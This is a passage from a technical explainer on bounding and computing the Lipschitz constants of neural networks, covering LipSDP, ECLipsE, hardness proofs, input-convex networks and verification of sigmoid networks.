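The remaining cause is ill-conditioning, which means that a matrix stretches some directions much more than others. For example, consider two layers without activations, where the first doubles any change along the direction (1, 1) and halves any change along (1, −1), and the second does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1, but each matrix has norm 2, so the product bound is 4. With ten such pairs in a row, the true constant is still 1, but the bound is about a million. Rescaling individual units cannot lower the bound, because each stretched direction involves both units.

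Kuang and colleagues prove that, when matrices without activations between them multiply to the identity, the product bound is exact only if every matrix stretches all directions equally. They also show that minimising the product bound leads to such matrices. This suggests that a large network has enough freedom to reduce its product bound during training while computing nearly the same function. The model is idealised, but the argument agrees with the measurements of Tsuzuku and colleagues, whose product-style bound was much tighter after they trained networks to have large certified radii. Some architectures use layers designed to keep the product bound tight.

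### LipSDP

For a trained network, a tighter bound has to come from better analysis. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced the most influential method, LipSDP, which uses a fact about activations that the product bound discards.

Compare the network's behaviour at two inputs. Let Δx be the difference between them, Δv the resulting change in what a hidden unit receives, and Δh the change in what it outputs. The product bound relies only on Δh being no larger in size than Δv. But ReLU never decreases, so Δh also has the same sign as Δv. In other words Δh lies between 0 and Δv, which is equivalent to the quadratic inequality

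Δh(Δv − Δh) ≥ 0.

More generally, if the activation's slope always lies between α and β, then (Δh − αΔv)(Δh − βΔv) ≤ 0. Kuang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with functions of the form σ(μx) − σ(λx). With μ = 3 and λ = 2, if we know only that the slope of σ has size at most 1, the Lipschitz bound is 3 + 2 = 5. If we also know that the slope of σ is never negative, the slope of the whole function must lie between −2 and 3, so the bound falls to 3.

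For a network with one hidden layer, Δv = W₁Δx and the output changes by W₂Δh. The aim is to find the smallest ρ for which the squared output change is at most ρ‖Δx‖². LipSDP gives each hidden unit i a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 and requires that

‖W₂Δh‖² − ρ‖Δx‖² + 2 Σᵢ λᵢ Δhᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δhᵢ) ≤ 0

for all vectors Δx and Δh. For any change that the real network can produce, the sum over units is at least zero. The first two terms together therefore cannot be positive, and √ρ is a valid bound on the Lipschitz constant.

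The left-hand side is a quadratic expression in the entries of Δx and Δh, so the requirement amounts to a condition on one symmetric matrix, written here with a semicolon between its two rows of blocks:

[ −ρI, W₁ᵀT ; TW₁, W₂ᵀW₂ − 2T ] ⪯ 0.

T is the diagonal matrix of multipliers, and "⪯ 0" means that zᵀMz ≤ 0 for every vector z, where M is the whole matrix. Minimising ρ under this condition is a semidefinite program (SDP), which standard software can solve to the global optimum. For a deeper network, the matrix has a row for every input value and every hidden unit.

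The two-unit network from the earlier worked example, m(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) − 0.5, shows the method at work. Its product bound is 2 and its exact constant is 1. If we set both multipliers and ρ to 1, the left-hand side of the requirement becomes

(Δh₁ − Δh₂)² − Δx² + 2Δh₁(Δx − Δh₁) + 2Δh₂(Δx − Δh₂) = −(Δx − Δh₁ − Δh₂)².

A negated square is never positive, so LipSDP proves the exact constant of 1.

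However, this calculation does not use the offsets. If the second unit's offset changes from −1 to 0, the two units cancel everywhere and the true constant is 0, but LipSDP still returns 1. LipSDP also ignores reachability, meaning which combinations of slopes the inputs can produce. For the dead network above, it cannot return less than 10⁶ because it allows for both units being on. LipSDP does automatically compensate for rescaling if each unit has its own multiplier.

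These omissions affect how to read the accuracy claims of Fazlyab and colleagues. On MNIST networks with five hidden layers, their bounds were tighter than those of SeqLip and another competitor, and they concluded that the bounds nearly matched the true constants. They compared their bounds with the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which they took to be a lower bound on the true constant. The dead network is a counterexample, since the product of its weights has size 10⁶ and its constant is 0. The norm of the product is instead a lower bound on LipSDP's estimate, because LipSDP must allow for every unit being on. The close match therefore shows that LipSDP did nearly as well as any method could if it treats all slopes between 0 and 1 as possible, but the true constants may be smaller.

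Fazlyab and colleagues list the sigmoid's slope range as 0 to 1, which is valid but wider than necessary. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) uses the actual range, 0 to 1/4, which shrinks the final bound by a factor of 4 for every sigmoid layer.

### Cost, and an error in the most accurate variant

Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three variants of LipSDP. LipSDP-Layer uses one multiplier per layer, LipSDP-Neuron uses one per unit, and LipSDP-Network adds a multiplier for every pair of units. More multipliers should give tighter bounds but take longer to optimise.

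On a nine-core computer with 16 GB of memory, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds for a single hidden layer of 500 units and 735 seconds for one of 3,000, so a sixfold increase in width raised the time about 140-fold. LipSDP-Layer took 3 and 473 seconds. For deep networks, the researchers split the network into short blocks, bounded each block with LipSDP and multiplied the results. LipSDP-Neuron could then process 500 layers of 100 units in about 12 minutes, and LipSDP-Layer in under 4. However, this method has all the problems of the product bound where blocks meet.

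LipSDP-Network turned out to be wrong because it assumes that the slope restriction also applies to differences between units, so that Δhᵢ − Δhⱼ must lie between 0 and Δvᵢ − Δvⱼ. Pauli and colleagues refuted this with two ReLU units. The input to the first rises from −1.5 to 0, and the input to the second rises from 0 to 1. The inputs change by 1.5 and 1, a difference of 0.5, but the outputs change by 0 and 1, a difference of −1, which is not between 0 and 0.5.

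The error can produce false certificates. Pauli and colleagues built a network with two tanh units that closely follows a cosine curve between −π/2 and π/2, so its steepest slope is about 1. LipSDP-Network would certify any positive Lipschitz constant for it, however small. The variants with one multiplier per unit or per layer are unaffected, and later work has kept to them. For example, *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) restricts T to a diagonal matrix explicitly to avoid this counterexample.

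### ECLipsE: one layer at a time

The LipSDP matrix grows with the total number of units, but most of it is zero, because each layer interacts only with its neighbours. Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, use this structure to replace the single large condition with a sequence of small ones. For activations with slopes between 0 and 1, they start from M₀ = I and compute

Mᵢ = Λᵢ − ¼ΛᵢWᵢMᵢ₋₁⁻¹WᵢᵀΛᵢ

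for each hidden layer i, where Λᵢ is a diagonal matrix containing that layer's multipliers. The LipSDP condition holds exactly when every Mᵢ is positive definite (zᵀMᵢz > 0 for every nonzero z) and M_{K−1} − F·W_KᵀW_K is too. The network's Lipschitz constant is then at most 1/√F.

Each Mᵢ works like a ruler that measures changes differently in different directions. Kuang and colleagues show that the size of a change, measured as ΔhᵢᵀMᵢΔhᵢ, never increases from one layer to the next:

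Δh_{K−1}ᵀM_{K−1}Δh_{K−1} ≤ … ≤ Δh₁ᵀM₁Δh₁ ≤ ‖Δx‖².

The product bound reduces each layer to one number, the most it can stretch any direction. A matrix Mᵢ also records which directions the earlier layers have stretched, so a large stretch adds little to the bound if the next layer shrinks that direction.

The accuracy loss comes from choosing the multipliers one layer at a time, not from splitting the condition. ECLipsE solves a small SDP at each layer, using only the weights up to the next layer, and never revises that layer's multipliers afterwards, whereas LipSDP optimises all the multipliers together. With one hidden layer there is only one set of multipliers to choose, so the two methods give the same answer.

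A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, needs no SDPs. It gives all the units in layer i the same multiplier,

λᵢ = 2 / ‖WᵢMᵢ₋₁⁻¹Wᵢᵀ‖₂,

so the work reduces to matrix algebra and a few spectral norms. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as a middle ground between the product bound and LipSDP. Substituting the formula for λᵢ into the one for Mᵢ shows what it can achieve. The result is never worse than the product bound, and it is better by at most a factor of √2 for each activation layer. For the two-unit network it gives 1.41, compared with 2 from the product bound and 1 from LipSDP. In a network with ten weight matrices, the largest possible improvement is about 23-fold, which would remove only a small part of the thousandfold excess that Scaman and Virmaux measured at that depth.

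Xu and Sivaranjani report speed-ups of up to several thousand times over earlier methods on deep networks, with bounds close to the best available. In *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) describe four refinements that keep the closed-form approach of ECLipsE-Fast but choose the multipliers differently. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) adapts the layer-by-layer scheme to local Lipschitz constants. EP-LipSDP reformulates LipSDP to use much less memory while keeping the same optimal value.

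Wang and colleagues tested these methods by using their Lipschitz bounds to bound how strongly a feedback system containing a neural network amplifies disturbances. A tighter Lipschitz bound gives a smaller amplification bound. For one system with a 100-layer network, the amplification bound was 7.35 with EP-LipSDP, 7.67 with ECLipsE, and between 9.47 and 14.74 with the four closed-form methods. At 5,000 layers of 50 units, all four closed-form methods finished, but EP-LipSDP ran out of memory on a 16 GB laptop and ECLipsE did not finish within an hour.

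### How much the better bounds recover

Kuang and colleagues tested how much of the improvement from semidefinite programming comes from rescaling alone. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 units on MNIST, stopping once it reached 97% test accuracy. Its product bound was 26.78. They then used a standard optimiser to rescale the units to minimise the product, which reduced the bound to 21.94 in 31 seconds. ECLipsE took 4 minutes 46 seconds and reached 17.88. They did not run LipSDP, which they expected to take several times longer.

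Rescaling alone achieved 54% of ECLipsE's reduction in the Lipschitz bound in about a ninth of the time. It made every certified radius 1.22 times as large, compared with 1.5 times for ECLipsE. These gains are modest, but the network has only two activation layers, and measurements by Scaman and Virmaux suggest that the bound can be tightened much more for deeper networks. Kuang and colleagues report that the difference between the two methods almost disappears for networks trained with an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each weight.

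The experiment does not show how close 17.88 is to the network's true Lipschitz constant. Neither rescaling nor ECLipsE uses the offsets, so both bounds still include any slack due to dead units or cancelling slopes. Removing this slack requires working out which activation patterns the inputs can produce, and computing the exact constant is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer.

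## Why is the exact constant of a ReLU network hard to compute?

The exact Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is the largest value in a finite list, but the list is usually too long to search in full. There is strong evidence from complexity theory that no efficient algorithm works for every network.

### One slope for each region

The matrices Dᵢ in the slope formula J(x) = W_K D_{K−1} … D₁W₁ stay the same as long as the activation pattern does, so the network is linear on the set of inputs that share a pattern. Each such set is a region with flat sides, because each unit adds one linear condition on the sign of its input. Together, these linear regions fill the input space.

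Since J(x) is constant within a region, the Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope across all regions. It clearly cannot be smaller. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that it cannot be larger for networks with one output. A straight line between any two inputs crosses finitely many regions, and on each stretch the output changes by at most the steepest slope times the stretch's length.

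Only patterns that some input produces count toward the constant, which is why the dead network in the previous section has a constant of 0. Jordan and Dimakis (2020) describe a subtler problem in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*. The function 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals x everywhere, so its slope is 1. But PyTorch, a standard deep learning library, takes the slope of ReLU at 0 to be 0, so it returns a slope of 2 for the whole function at x = 0. They prove that for almost every choice of weights, this kind of error cannot occur.

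### Counting the regions

With one hidden layer, each unit switches on or off along a flat boundary, which is a straight line if there are two inputs. Since n lines divide the plane into at most 1 + n + n(n−1)/2 regions, twenty units give at most 211 regions, far fewer than the roughly one million conceivable on/off patterns. With d inputs, the number of regions grows at most in proportion to nᵈ.

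Each further layer cuts these regions into smaller ones. Inside a single region, the units of the next layer receive linear functions of the network's input, so they add up to n more flat boundaries there. A network with ℓ weight matrices and at most n units in each of its ℓ − 1 hidden layers therefore has

O(n^((ℓ−1)d))

regions. Froese and colleagues turn this argument into an exact algorithm. It cuts the input space layer by layer, uses linear programming to discard any piece without an interior, and computes the slope in each piece that remains. Its running time is n^((ℓ−1)d) times a polynomial in the size of the network's description. A sigmoid network has no such finite list to work through.

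The number of regions quickly becomes too large to check. The deepest two-input network that Scaman and Virmaux trained had nine hidden layers of 20 units, so it could have up to 211⁹ regions, or about 8 × 10²⁰. With more inputs, even a shallow network can have more regions than that. If an MNIST network has a single hidden layer of 100 units whose weight vectors are linearly independent, each of the 2¹⁰⁰ on/off patterns occurs for some list of 784 input numbers, which gives about 1.3 × 10³⁰ regions. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need 40 trillion years.

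A problem can be easy to solve even when the list of possibilities is long. Navigation software quickly finds the shortest route between two towns, although a road map contains an astronomical number of routes. To show that the Lipschitz constant has no comparable shortcut, researchers have related it to problems for which decades of work have produced no fast algorithm.

### Choosing which units are on

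Consider a network with one hidden layer, a single output, no offsets and output weights that all equal 1:

f(x) = ReLU(a₁·x) + … + ReLU(aₙ·x).

In each region, the slope is the sum of the vectors aᵣ of the units that are on. In ℓ2, the Lipschitz constant is therefore the length of the longest vector that can be made by adding some of the aᵣ. Some input always has this vector as its slope. If z is the longest sum, the input x = z turns on exactly the units in that sum, because otherwise adding or removing one vector would produce a longer sum.

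Building the sum one vector at a time can fail to find the longest sum. Among (3, 0), (−2, 2) and (−2, −2), the longest vector is the first, with length 3, and adding either of the others gives a shorter sum. The best choice leaves the first vector out, since the other two add up to (−4, 0), which has length 4. With hundreds of vectors in hundreds of dimensions, it is hard to rule out such cases without trying a vast number of combinations.

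Scaman and Virmaux proved that this difficulty is fundamental. Let σᵣ be 1 if unit r is on and 0 if it is off. The squared length of the sum is then

σᵀHσ, where Hᵣₛ = aᵣ·aₛ.

This is a convex quadratic function of σ, and the possible patterns are the corners of a hypercube. Allowing values between 0 and 1 does not help, because a convex function on a cube reaches its maximum at a corner. Maximising a convex quadratic over a hypercube is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe no such algorithm exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

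For example, suppose that some pairs of people in a group are rivals, and we want to split the group into two teams that separate as many of these pairs as possible. We can build a network with one hidden unit per person and one input per rival pair, where the units that are on represent one team and the units that are off represent the other. For each pair, one rival's vector has a 1 in that position, the other's has a −1, and everyone else's has a 0. When we add the vectors of the units that are on, the sum has a 1 or −1 in that position if only one of the two rivals' units is on. It has a 0 if both are on, because the entries cancel, or if both are off. The squared length of the sum is therefore the number of separated pairs, and the Lipschitz constant L is the square root of the largest possible number. For three people who are all rivals, two teams can separate at most two of the three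 pairs, so L = √2.

Computer scientists know this problem as MAX-CUT, and even close approximations are hard to compute. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (Li, Liu and You, 2026) uses almost the same one-hidden-layer network in a proof about optimisation problems in control engineering. It shows that approximating the constant within any fixed factor below √(17/16), an error of about 3%, is NP-hard.

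Certifying robustness without a Lipschitz constant is also hard. Katz and colleagues, who built the early verifier Reluplex, showed in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a given property is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample is easy, but finding one, or proving that none exists, again involves choosing among activation patterns.

### Rough estimates

A certificate can still be useful if the estimate of the constant is off by a few per cent, or even a factor of two. For networks with more layers, however, Jordan and Dimakis proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate of the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ constant even within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network's description. They proved this by encoding in a network the problem of finding the largest set of points in a graph with no two of them connected, which is known to be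 hard to approximate.

Froese and colleagues strengthened this result by showing that, with three or more weight matrices, approximating the constant within any factor is NP-hard for every ℓp norm. Deciding whether the output of a one-hidden-layer network f is ever positive is already NP-hard, and the main step of the proof passes that output through one more ReLU unit. If f is never positive, ReLU(f) is zero everywhere and its Lipschitz constant is 0; otherwise, the constant is positive. Any estimate that is correct within some factor must be 0 in the first case and positive in the second, so computing one would determine whether f is ever positive.

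The argument may look like a trick that depends on comparing numbers with zero, but a small change removes that feature. Add a separate input t and consider

g(x, t) = t + 1000 · ReLU(f(x)).

Its ℓ2 constant is 1 if f is never positive. If f is positive for some input, the constant is at least 4,000 for the networks Froese and colleagues use in their proof. Replacing 1000 with a larger number widens the gap.

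This limits the product bound and LipSDP from the previous section, which are always valid and take polynomial time. Unless P = NP, every method with these two properties must overestimate the constants of some networks by arbitrarily large factors. Better methods can change which networks have loose bounds, but they can't make the bounds tight for all networks.

### Few inputs

The NP-hardness proofs so far use networks with many inputs. Some applications have only a few inputs, and researchers often assume that images and other high-dimensional data lie near a surface of much lower dimension. For a fixed number of inputs d and a fixed depth, enumerating the regions takes polynomial time, but the exponent grows with d. With one hidden layer of n = 1,000 units and d = 10 inputs, nᵈ is 10³⁰, while an algorithm that took 2ᵈ · n² steps would need about a billion.

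An algorithm is fixed-parameter tractable in d if its running time is some function of d times a fixed power of the problem's size, as this hypothetical algorithm's is. W[1]-hardness is evidence that a problem has no such algorithm, much as NP-hardness is evidence that it has no polynomial-time algorithm. The standard example is finding k people among n who all know one another. Trying every group takes about nᵏ steps, and every known method has an exponent that grows with k. A fixed-parameter algorithm for any W[1]-hard problem would give one for this problem too.

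Froese and colleagues proved that computing the Lipschitz constant is W[1]-hard in d, even with one hidden layer. Their proof turns the search for mutual acquaintances into a network:

1. Take k groups of people and look for one person from each group such that all k know one another. Give each person a number from a list in which no two pairs have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 13.
2. Give the network one input per group. For each member of a group, three ReLU units produce a narrow spike of height 1 when that group's input is near the member's number.
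3. For every two people from different groups who know each other, three more units produce a spike when the sum of their groups' inputs is near the sum of their numbers. Since no two pairs have the same sum, the spike identifies the pair.
4. Add up all the spikes. There is one possible spike for each of the k groups and one for each of the k(k−1)/2 pairs of groups, so the total can reach T = k + k(k−1)/2. It does so only if k mutual acquaintances exist, and otherwise it is at most T − 1.

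Adding one more input, y, which shifts all the others by T·y, turns this difference in height into a difference in slope. If mutual acquaintances exist, all T spikes can rise together, and the slope reaches at least 8T². If they don't, at least one spike is always missing, and the slope is at most 8T² − 8. For three groups, T is 6, so the Lipschitz constant is either at least 288 or at most 280. Computing the constant to within 1% would therefore reveal whether the three people exist, even though the network has only four inputs.

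The same proof limits how much any algorithm can improve on enumeration, if we assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP. The hypothesis concerns logic puzzles with n true-or-false variables, in which each condition involves three of them, and states that the time needed to solve them grows exponentially with n in the worst case. If it is true, then for any fixed number of layers the exponent in the running time must grow at least in proportion to d. Froese and colleagues therefore call enumeration "essentially optimal", but they leave open whether the exponent could be a fraction of d. In the example with 1,000 units and 10 inputs, halving the exponent would reduce 10³⁰ steps to 10¹⁵.

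Depth makes the problem harder still, because each additional hidden layer can evaluate another level of "and" or "or" in a logical formula. With ℓ weight matrices, the problem is hard for W[ℓ−1], a class that researchers believe contains harder problems as ℓ grows.

### One input is enough

A network with one input and one hidden layer is easy to analyse. Each unit switches at a single point on the line, so n units create at most n + 1 regions, and a computer can check them all. Depth changes this, because a later layer can fold the line back on itself. The tent function

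g(x) = ReLU(2x) − 2 · ReLU(2x − 1)

rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 on the second half. Applying it twice gives two peaks, and applying it n times gives a sawtooth with 2ⁿ straight pieces, each with a slope of 2ⁿ or −2ⁿ. Fifty tents need only 100 ReLU units, but they divide the interval into about 10¹⁵ pieces.

Li, Liu and You use these pieces to represent every way of assigning "true" or "false" to n variables, with one small interval for each assignment. Further units test a list of conditions, each of the form "this variable or that one", where either may be negated. Every condition that an assignment satisfies adds an identical small peak over its interval, with slopes of 2ⁿ⁺¹ and −2ⁿ⁺¹. The peaks line up exactly, so their slopes add up, and

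L = 2ⁿ⁺¹ × the largest number of conditions that one assignment can satisfy.

Finding that number is NP-hard, even to within any factor below 22/21, or about 5%. The same is therefore true of the Lipschitz constant of a deep network with a single input, even if its weights are limited to 0, ±1 and ±2. Froese and colleagues proved a stronger result with a different construction. If the depth is unlimited, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the constant of one-input networks to within any factor, unless P = NP.

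### Worst cases and trained networks

These theorems concern the hardest networks of a given size. The NP-hardness results depend on the unproved assumption that P ≠ NP, and the results for networks with few inputs depend on stronger ones. The proofs use networks that encode graphs and logical formulas. The theorems do not show that training on images produces such networks, or that a typical trained network is hard to analyse. Jordan and Dimakis note that solvers for this type of problem usually finish much sooner than in the worst case. Their exact method, LipMIP, took about a minute on average for small MNIST networks, but they do not expect it to work for large image classifiers.

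There is no simple way to recognise an easy network either. Froese and colleagues show that computing the exact constant remains hard for a single hidden layer even when each unit has only a few nonzero weights, none of them very large. An efficient exact method would need networks with few regions that are easy to list, and Froese and colleagues consider it unclear which natural assumptions would ensure this or whether trained networks satisfy them. They recommend special architectures, or training methods that make the finished network easy to verify.

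A certificate also does not need the exact constant, and experiments by Tsuzuku and colleagues suggest that training can bring a simple bound much closer to the exact value. This is possible even though the constant is hard to compute for arbitrary networks, because the designer chooses which network to certify.

### Convex networks

Input-convex networks are the best-studied restricted class. All their weights after the first layer are zero or positive, so with ReLU units each output is a convex function of the input. Minimizing such a function takes polynomial time, whereas minimizing the output of a general ReLU network is NP-hard. The Lipschitz constant, however, involves a maximum, and whether convexity helps to compute it depends on the norm.

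The earlier example, f(x) = ReLU(a₁·x) + … + ReLU(aₙ·x), is input-convex because its output weights are all 1. When changes in x are measured in ℓ1, the sum of their absolute entries, L is the steepest slope along any single input. The largest slope along input i is the sum of the positive i-th entries of the vectors aᵣ, and the most negative slope is the sum of the negative ones. L is therefore the largest of these sums in absolute value. Froese and colleagues extend this exact computation to input-convex networks of any depth, using only 2d linear programs.

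In ℓ∞, each input can move up or down by the full amount, so the method has to solve a linear program for every combination of directions. There are 2ᵈ combinations, which is 1,024 for 10 inputs but about 10²³⁶ for an MNIST image. In ℓ2, there are infinitely many directions, and no short list of them is sufficient. The network in Scaman and Virmaux's proof was already input-convex, so their result applies here too.

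| Changes measured in | General network, one hidden layer | Input-convex network |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | NP-hard and W[1]-hard | polynomial time |
| ℓ2 | NP-hard and W[1]-hard | NP-hard and W[1]-hard |
| ℓ∞ | NP-hard and W[1]-hard | 2ᵈ times a polynomial |

The W[1]-hardness of the convex ℓ2 case was open until August 2026. Earlier proofs used negative output weights to make slopes cancel, which input-convex networks cannot do. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, found a construction without cancellation. Das, Froese and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Complexity of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks*, proved W[1]-hardness for input-convex networks under every ℓp norm with a rational p strictly between 1 and infinity. They report that another team reached similar results independently and that an AI system also proved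 the ℓ2 case.

The easy ℓ1 case is of limited use for classification, because a pairwise certificate needs the constant of the difference between two scores, and the difference between two convex functions is generally not convex. In fact, any ReLU network with one hidden layer and one output is the difference between two convex ones. Adding the two scores' separate constants still gives a certificate, but a looser one.

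### Approximation with few inputs

For input-convex networks with one hidden layer and few inputs, the constant can be approximated well in every norm. Froese and colleagues describe a sampling method by Shenmaier whose running time, for d inputs and an error of ε, is (1 + 2/ε)ᵈ times a polynomial in d and the number of units. For an error of 10%, the first factor is 21ᵈ, or about 4 million for 5 inputs and 3 × 10²⁶ for 20. Adding units increases the running time much less than it does in enumeration, where the number of units is raised to a power that grows with d.

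Their own method first replaces the n vectors aᵣ with a much smaller set that has nearly the same sums. The size of this set depends on d and ε but not on n, so enumerating its sums is feasible when d is small. The worst-case running time is longer than Shenmaier's, though they suggest that it may be faster in practice. Both methods are slow at high accuracy. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana proved that, under standard assumptions, no deterministic algorithm can have a running time that combines an arbitrary function of d with a fixed power of 1/ε, so the rate at which the running time grows as ε shrinks must depend on d.

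A certificate based on such an estimate also needs a correction, because Shenmaier's method may return a value up to a fraction ε below the true constant. Dividing the estimate by 1 − ε gives a valid upper bound whenever the sampling succeeds. A single run succeeds with a probability of at least about 63%, and taking the largest value from ten independent runs raises this to more than 99.99%.

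## What is different about sigmoid networks?

A sigmoid network with four hidden layers has a product bound 4⁴ = 256 times smaller than a ReLU network with the same weight matrices, because the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4. Larger weights can cancel this advantage, and the exact methods that work for ReLU networks do not apply to a curved activation. However, the sigmoid's smoothness allows a kind of certificate that ReLU networks cannot have.

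### Larger weights can cancel the factor of 4

Near zero, σ(t) is about 1/2 + t/4, so the sigmoid in each hidden layer shrinks small differences between its inputs to about a quarter of their size. A network that has to tell a 3 from an 8 after several layers needs larger weights to restore those differences.

The activation tanh, which rises from −1 to 1 with a maximum slope of 1, shows that the cancellation can be exact. It is a rescaled sigmoid:

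tanh(t) = 2σ(2t) − 1.

Because tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1, where σ is the sigmoid, we can turn any tanh network into a sigmoid network with identical outputs. We double the weights and offset going into each hidden unit, double the weights coming out, and adjust the next layer's offsets to account for the −1. Each hidden layer then multiplies the product of the norms by 2 × 2 = 4, but the sigmoid's Lipschitz constant of 1/4 cancels this factor, so the two networks have the same product bound.

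Training does not have to produce such large weights, but there is indirect evidence that it can. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, trained sigmoid networks on MNIST and computed an upper bound on their curvature (how fast their slopes can change). Under ordinary training, the bound rose steeply with depth even though its formula includes factors of 1/4 for the additional layers, so the trained weights were large enough to more than offset those factors.

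### Saturation

The sigmoid's slope is steepest at t = 0. It is about 38 times smaller at t = 5 and about 5,500 times smaller at t = 10. A unit is saturated when its input lies on one of the curve's flat ends. The product bound assumes every unit is at its steepest point at once, even if most are saturated at most inputs.

A single unit shows how much this can matter. Let

m(x) = σ(10x) − 1/2,

and let the decision be the sign of m(x), so that the boundary is at x = 0. At x = 1 the unit is saturated, with a margin of almost exactly 0.5 and a slope of only 0.00045. The true distance to the boundary is 1.

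The steepest slope anywhere is 10 × 1/4 = 2.5, so the global certificate gives a radius of 0.5/2.5 = 0.2. The local certificate uses only the steepest slope between 1 − R and 1 + R, which is the slope at 1 − R for any R up to 1. The largest radius it can certify is about 0.745, because at R = 0.745 the steepest slope in that interval is about 0.67, and 0.5/0.67 is about 0.745.

*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) proposes another way to benefit from saturation. An ordinary Lipschitz constant covers every pair of inputs, but a certificate for an input x only compares x with other inputs. The paper's anchored Lipschitz constant therefore fixes one of the two inputs at x. On a graph, it is the slope of the steepest straight line from the point at x to any other point on the curve. For tanh at an input of 2, it is less than 0.582, while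 the ordinary constant is 1. For the unit above, it is 0.74.

| Method | Bound on the slope | Radius at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Global constant | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Anchored constant | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Local certificate | 0.67 (between x = 0.255 and x = 1.745) | 0.745 |
| True distance | | 1 |

Raising the weight from 10 to 100 leaves every decision unchanged but makes the unit steeper at the decision boundary and flatter elsewhere. At x = 1, the radius certified with the global Lipschitz constant falls to 0.02, while the best radius certified with a local constant rises to about 0.95.

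### Why exact methods fail

A sigmoid unit's slope can take any value above 0 and up to 1/4, so exact methods can't search a finite list of slopes as they can for ReLU networks. For example, the mixed-integer method that Tjeng and colleagues used on MNIST relies on ReLU units being either on or off, and sigmoid units have no such states.

A computer can still divide the ball around an input into smaller and smaller pieces and bound the margin on each piece. With fine enough pieces, this will determine whether the smallest margin in the ball is positive or negative, unless it is exactly zero. In that case the search may never end, because bounds of finite precision cannot rule out an extremely small nonzero value. For a ReLU network with rational weights, the smallest margin over a box of inputs is a fraction that a computer can calculate exactly. For a sigmoid network, it may involve exponentials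 inside other exponentials, and there is no proven general method for telling whether such a number is zero.

A problem is decidable if some algorithm always solves it correctly in finite time. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) wrote in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* that they knew of no algorithm guaranteed to verify networks with smooth activations correctly in finite time.

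### One hidden layer

In a network with a single hidden layer, a change of variable can remove the exponentials. Suppose we want to know whether m(x) = σ(10x) − 1/2 stays positive for x between ln 2 and ln 4. If z = e⁻ˣ, then σ(10x) = 1/(1 + z¹⁰) and z lies between 1/4 and 1/2. Now we only need to check whether z¹⁰ is always less than 1 on that interval, which involves only multiplication and comparison.

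In *Verisig*, Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) extended this to any number of inputs and hidden units. They rescale the inputs so that all the first-layer weights become integers, which turns each exponential into a product of whole-number powers. Alfred Tarski's earlier algorithm decides any statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and comparison, so it can decide these questions too.

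Ivanov and colleagues' theorem requires e raised to each first-layer offset, and to each rescaled input limit, to be a rational number. They consider this condition mild because arbitrarily small changes to the offsets and limits can satisfy it. But e raised to a nonzero rational number is always irrational, so a network whose offsets are ordinary nonzero decimals never meets the condition exactly, and a proof for the adjusted network doesn't strictly apply to the original.

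The change of variable fails for deeper networks. For example, σ(σ(x)) contains e raised to the power −1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Substituting z for e⁻ˣ removes the inner exponential but leaves the outer one.

### Tarski's exponential function problem

Tarski's exponential function problem, open since the 1950s, asks whether an algorithm can still decide every statement about real numbers when the statements may also use eˣ. Isac and colleagues proved that this problem is equivalent to whether verification is decidable for networks with a particular set of activations.

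An algorithm for Tarski's exponential function problem would also be an exact verifier for sigmoid networks. The equation y = σ(x) is equivalent to (eˣ + 1)y = eˣ, so a whole network and a question about its robustness can be written as a single statement about real numbers and the exponential function, which the algorithm could decide.

For the other direction, they had to show that an exact verifier would solve Tarski's problem. A network's layers can add numbers and multiply them by constants, but they cannot directly multiply two variables. Logarithms solve this, because for positive numbers ab = c exactly when ln a + ln b = ln c. To obtain logarithms from activations, they used the identity

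σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(1 + x) = ln x for x between 0 and 1.

Multiplication and logarithms can be used to build the function exp(1/(1 + x²)). An earlier theorem by Macintyre and Wilkie shows that an algorithm for statements using this function would be enough to solve the full problem.

The term ln(1 + x) comes from a rarely used activation, NLReLU(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1), which the proof needs. So for networks with only sigmoid units, a positive answer to Tarski's problem would provide an exact verifier, but a negative answer would not rule one out.

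### Schanuel's conjecture

Macintyre and Wilkie also proved that the answer to Tarski's problem is positive if Schanuel's conjecture is true. The conjecture starts from m complex numbers c₁, …, cₘ that are linearly independent over the rationals, which means that adding up rational multiples of them never gives zero unless all the multiples are zero. It states that at least m of the 2m numbers

c₁, …, cₘ, e^c₁, …, e^cₘ

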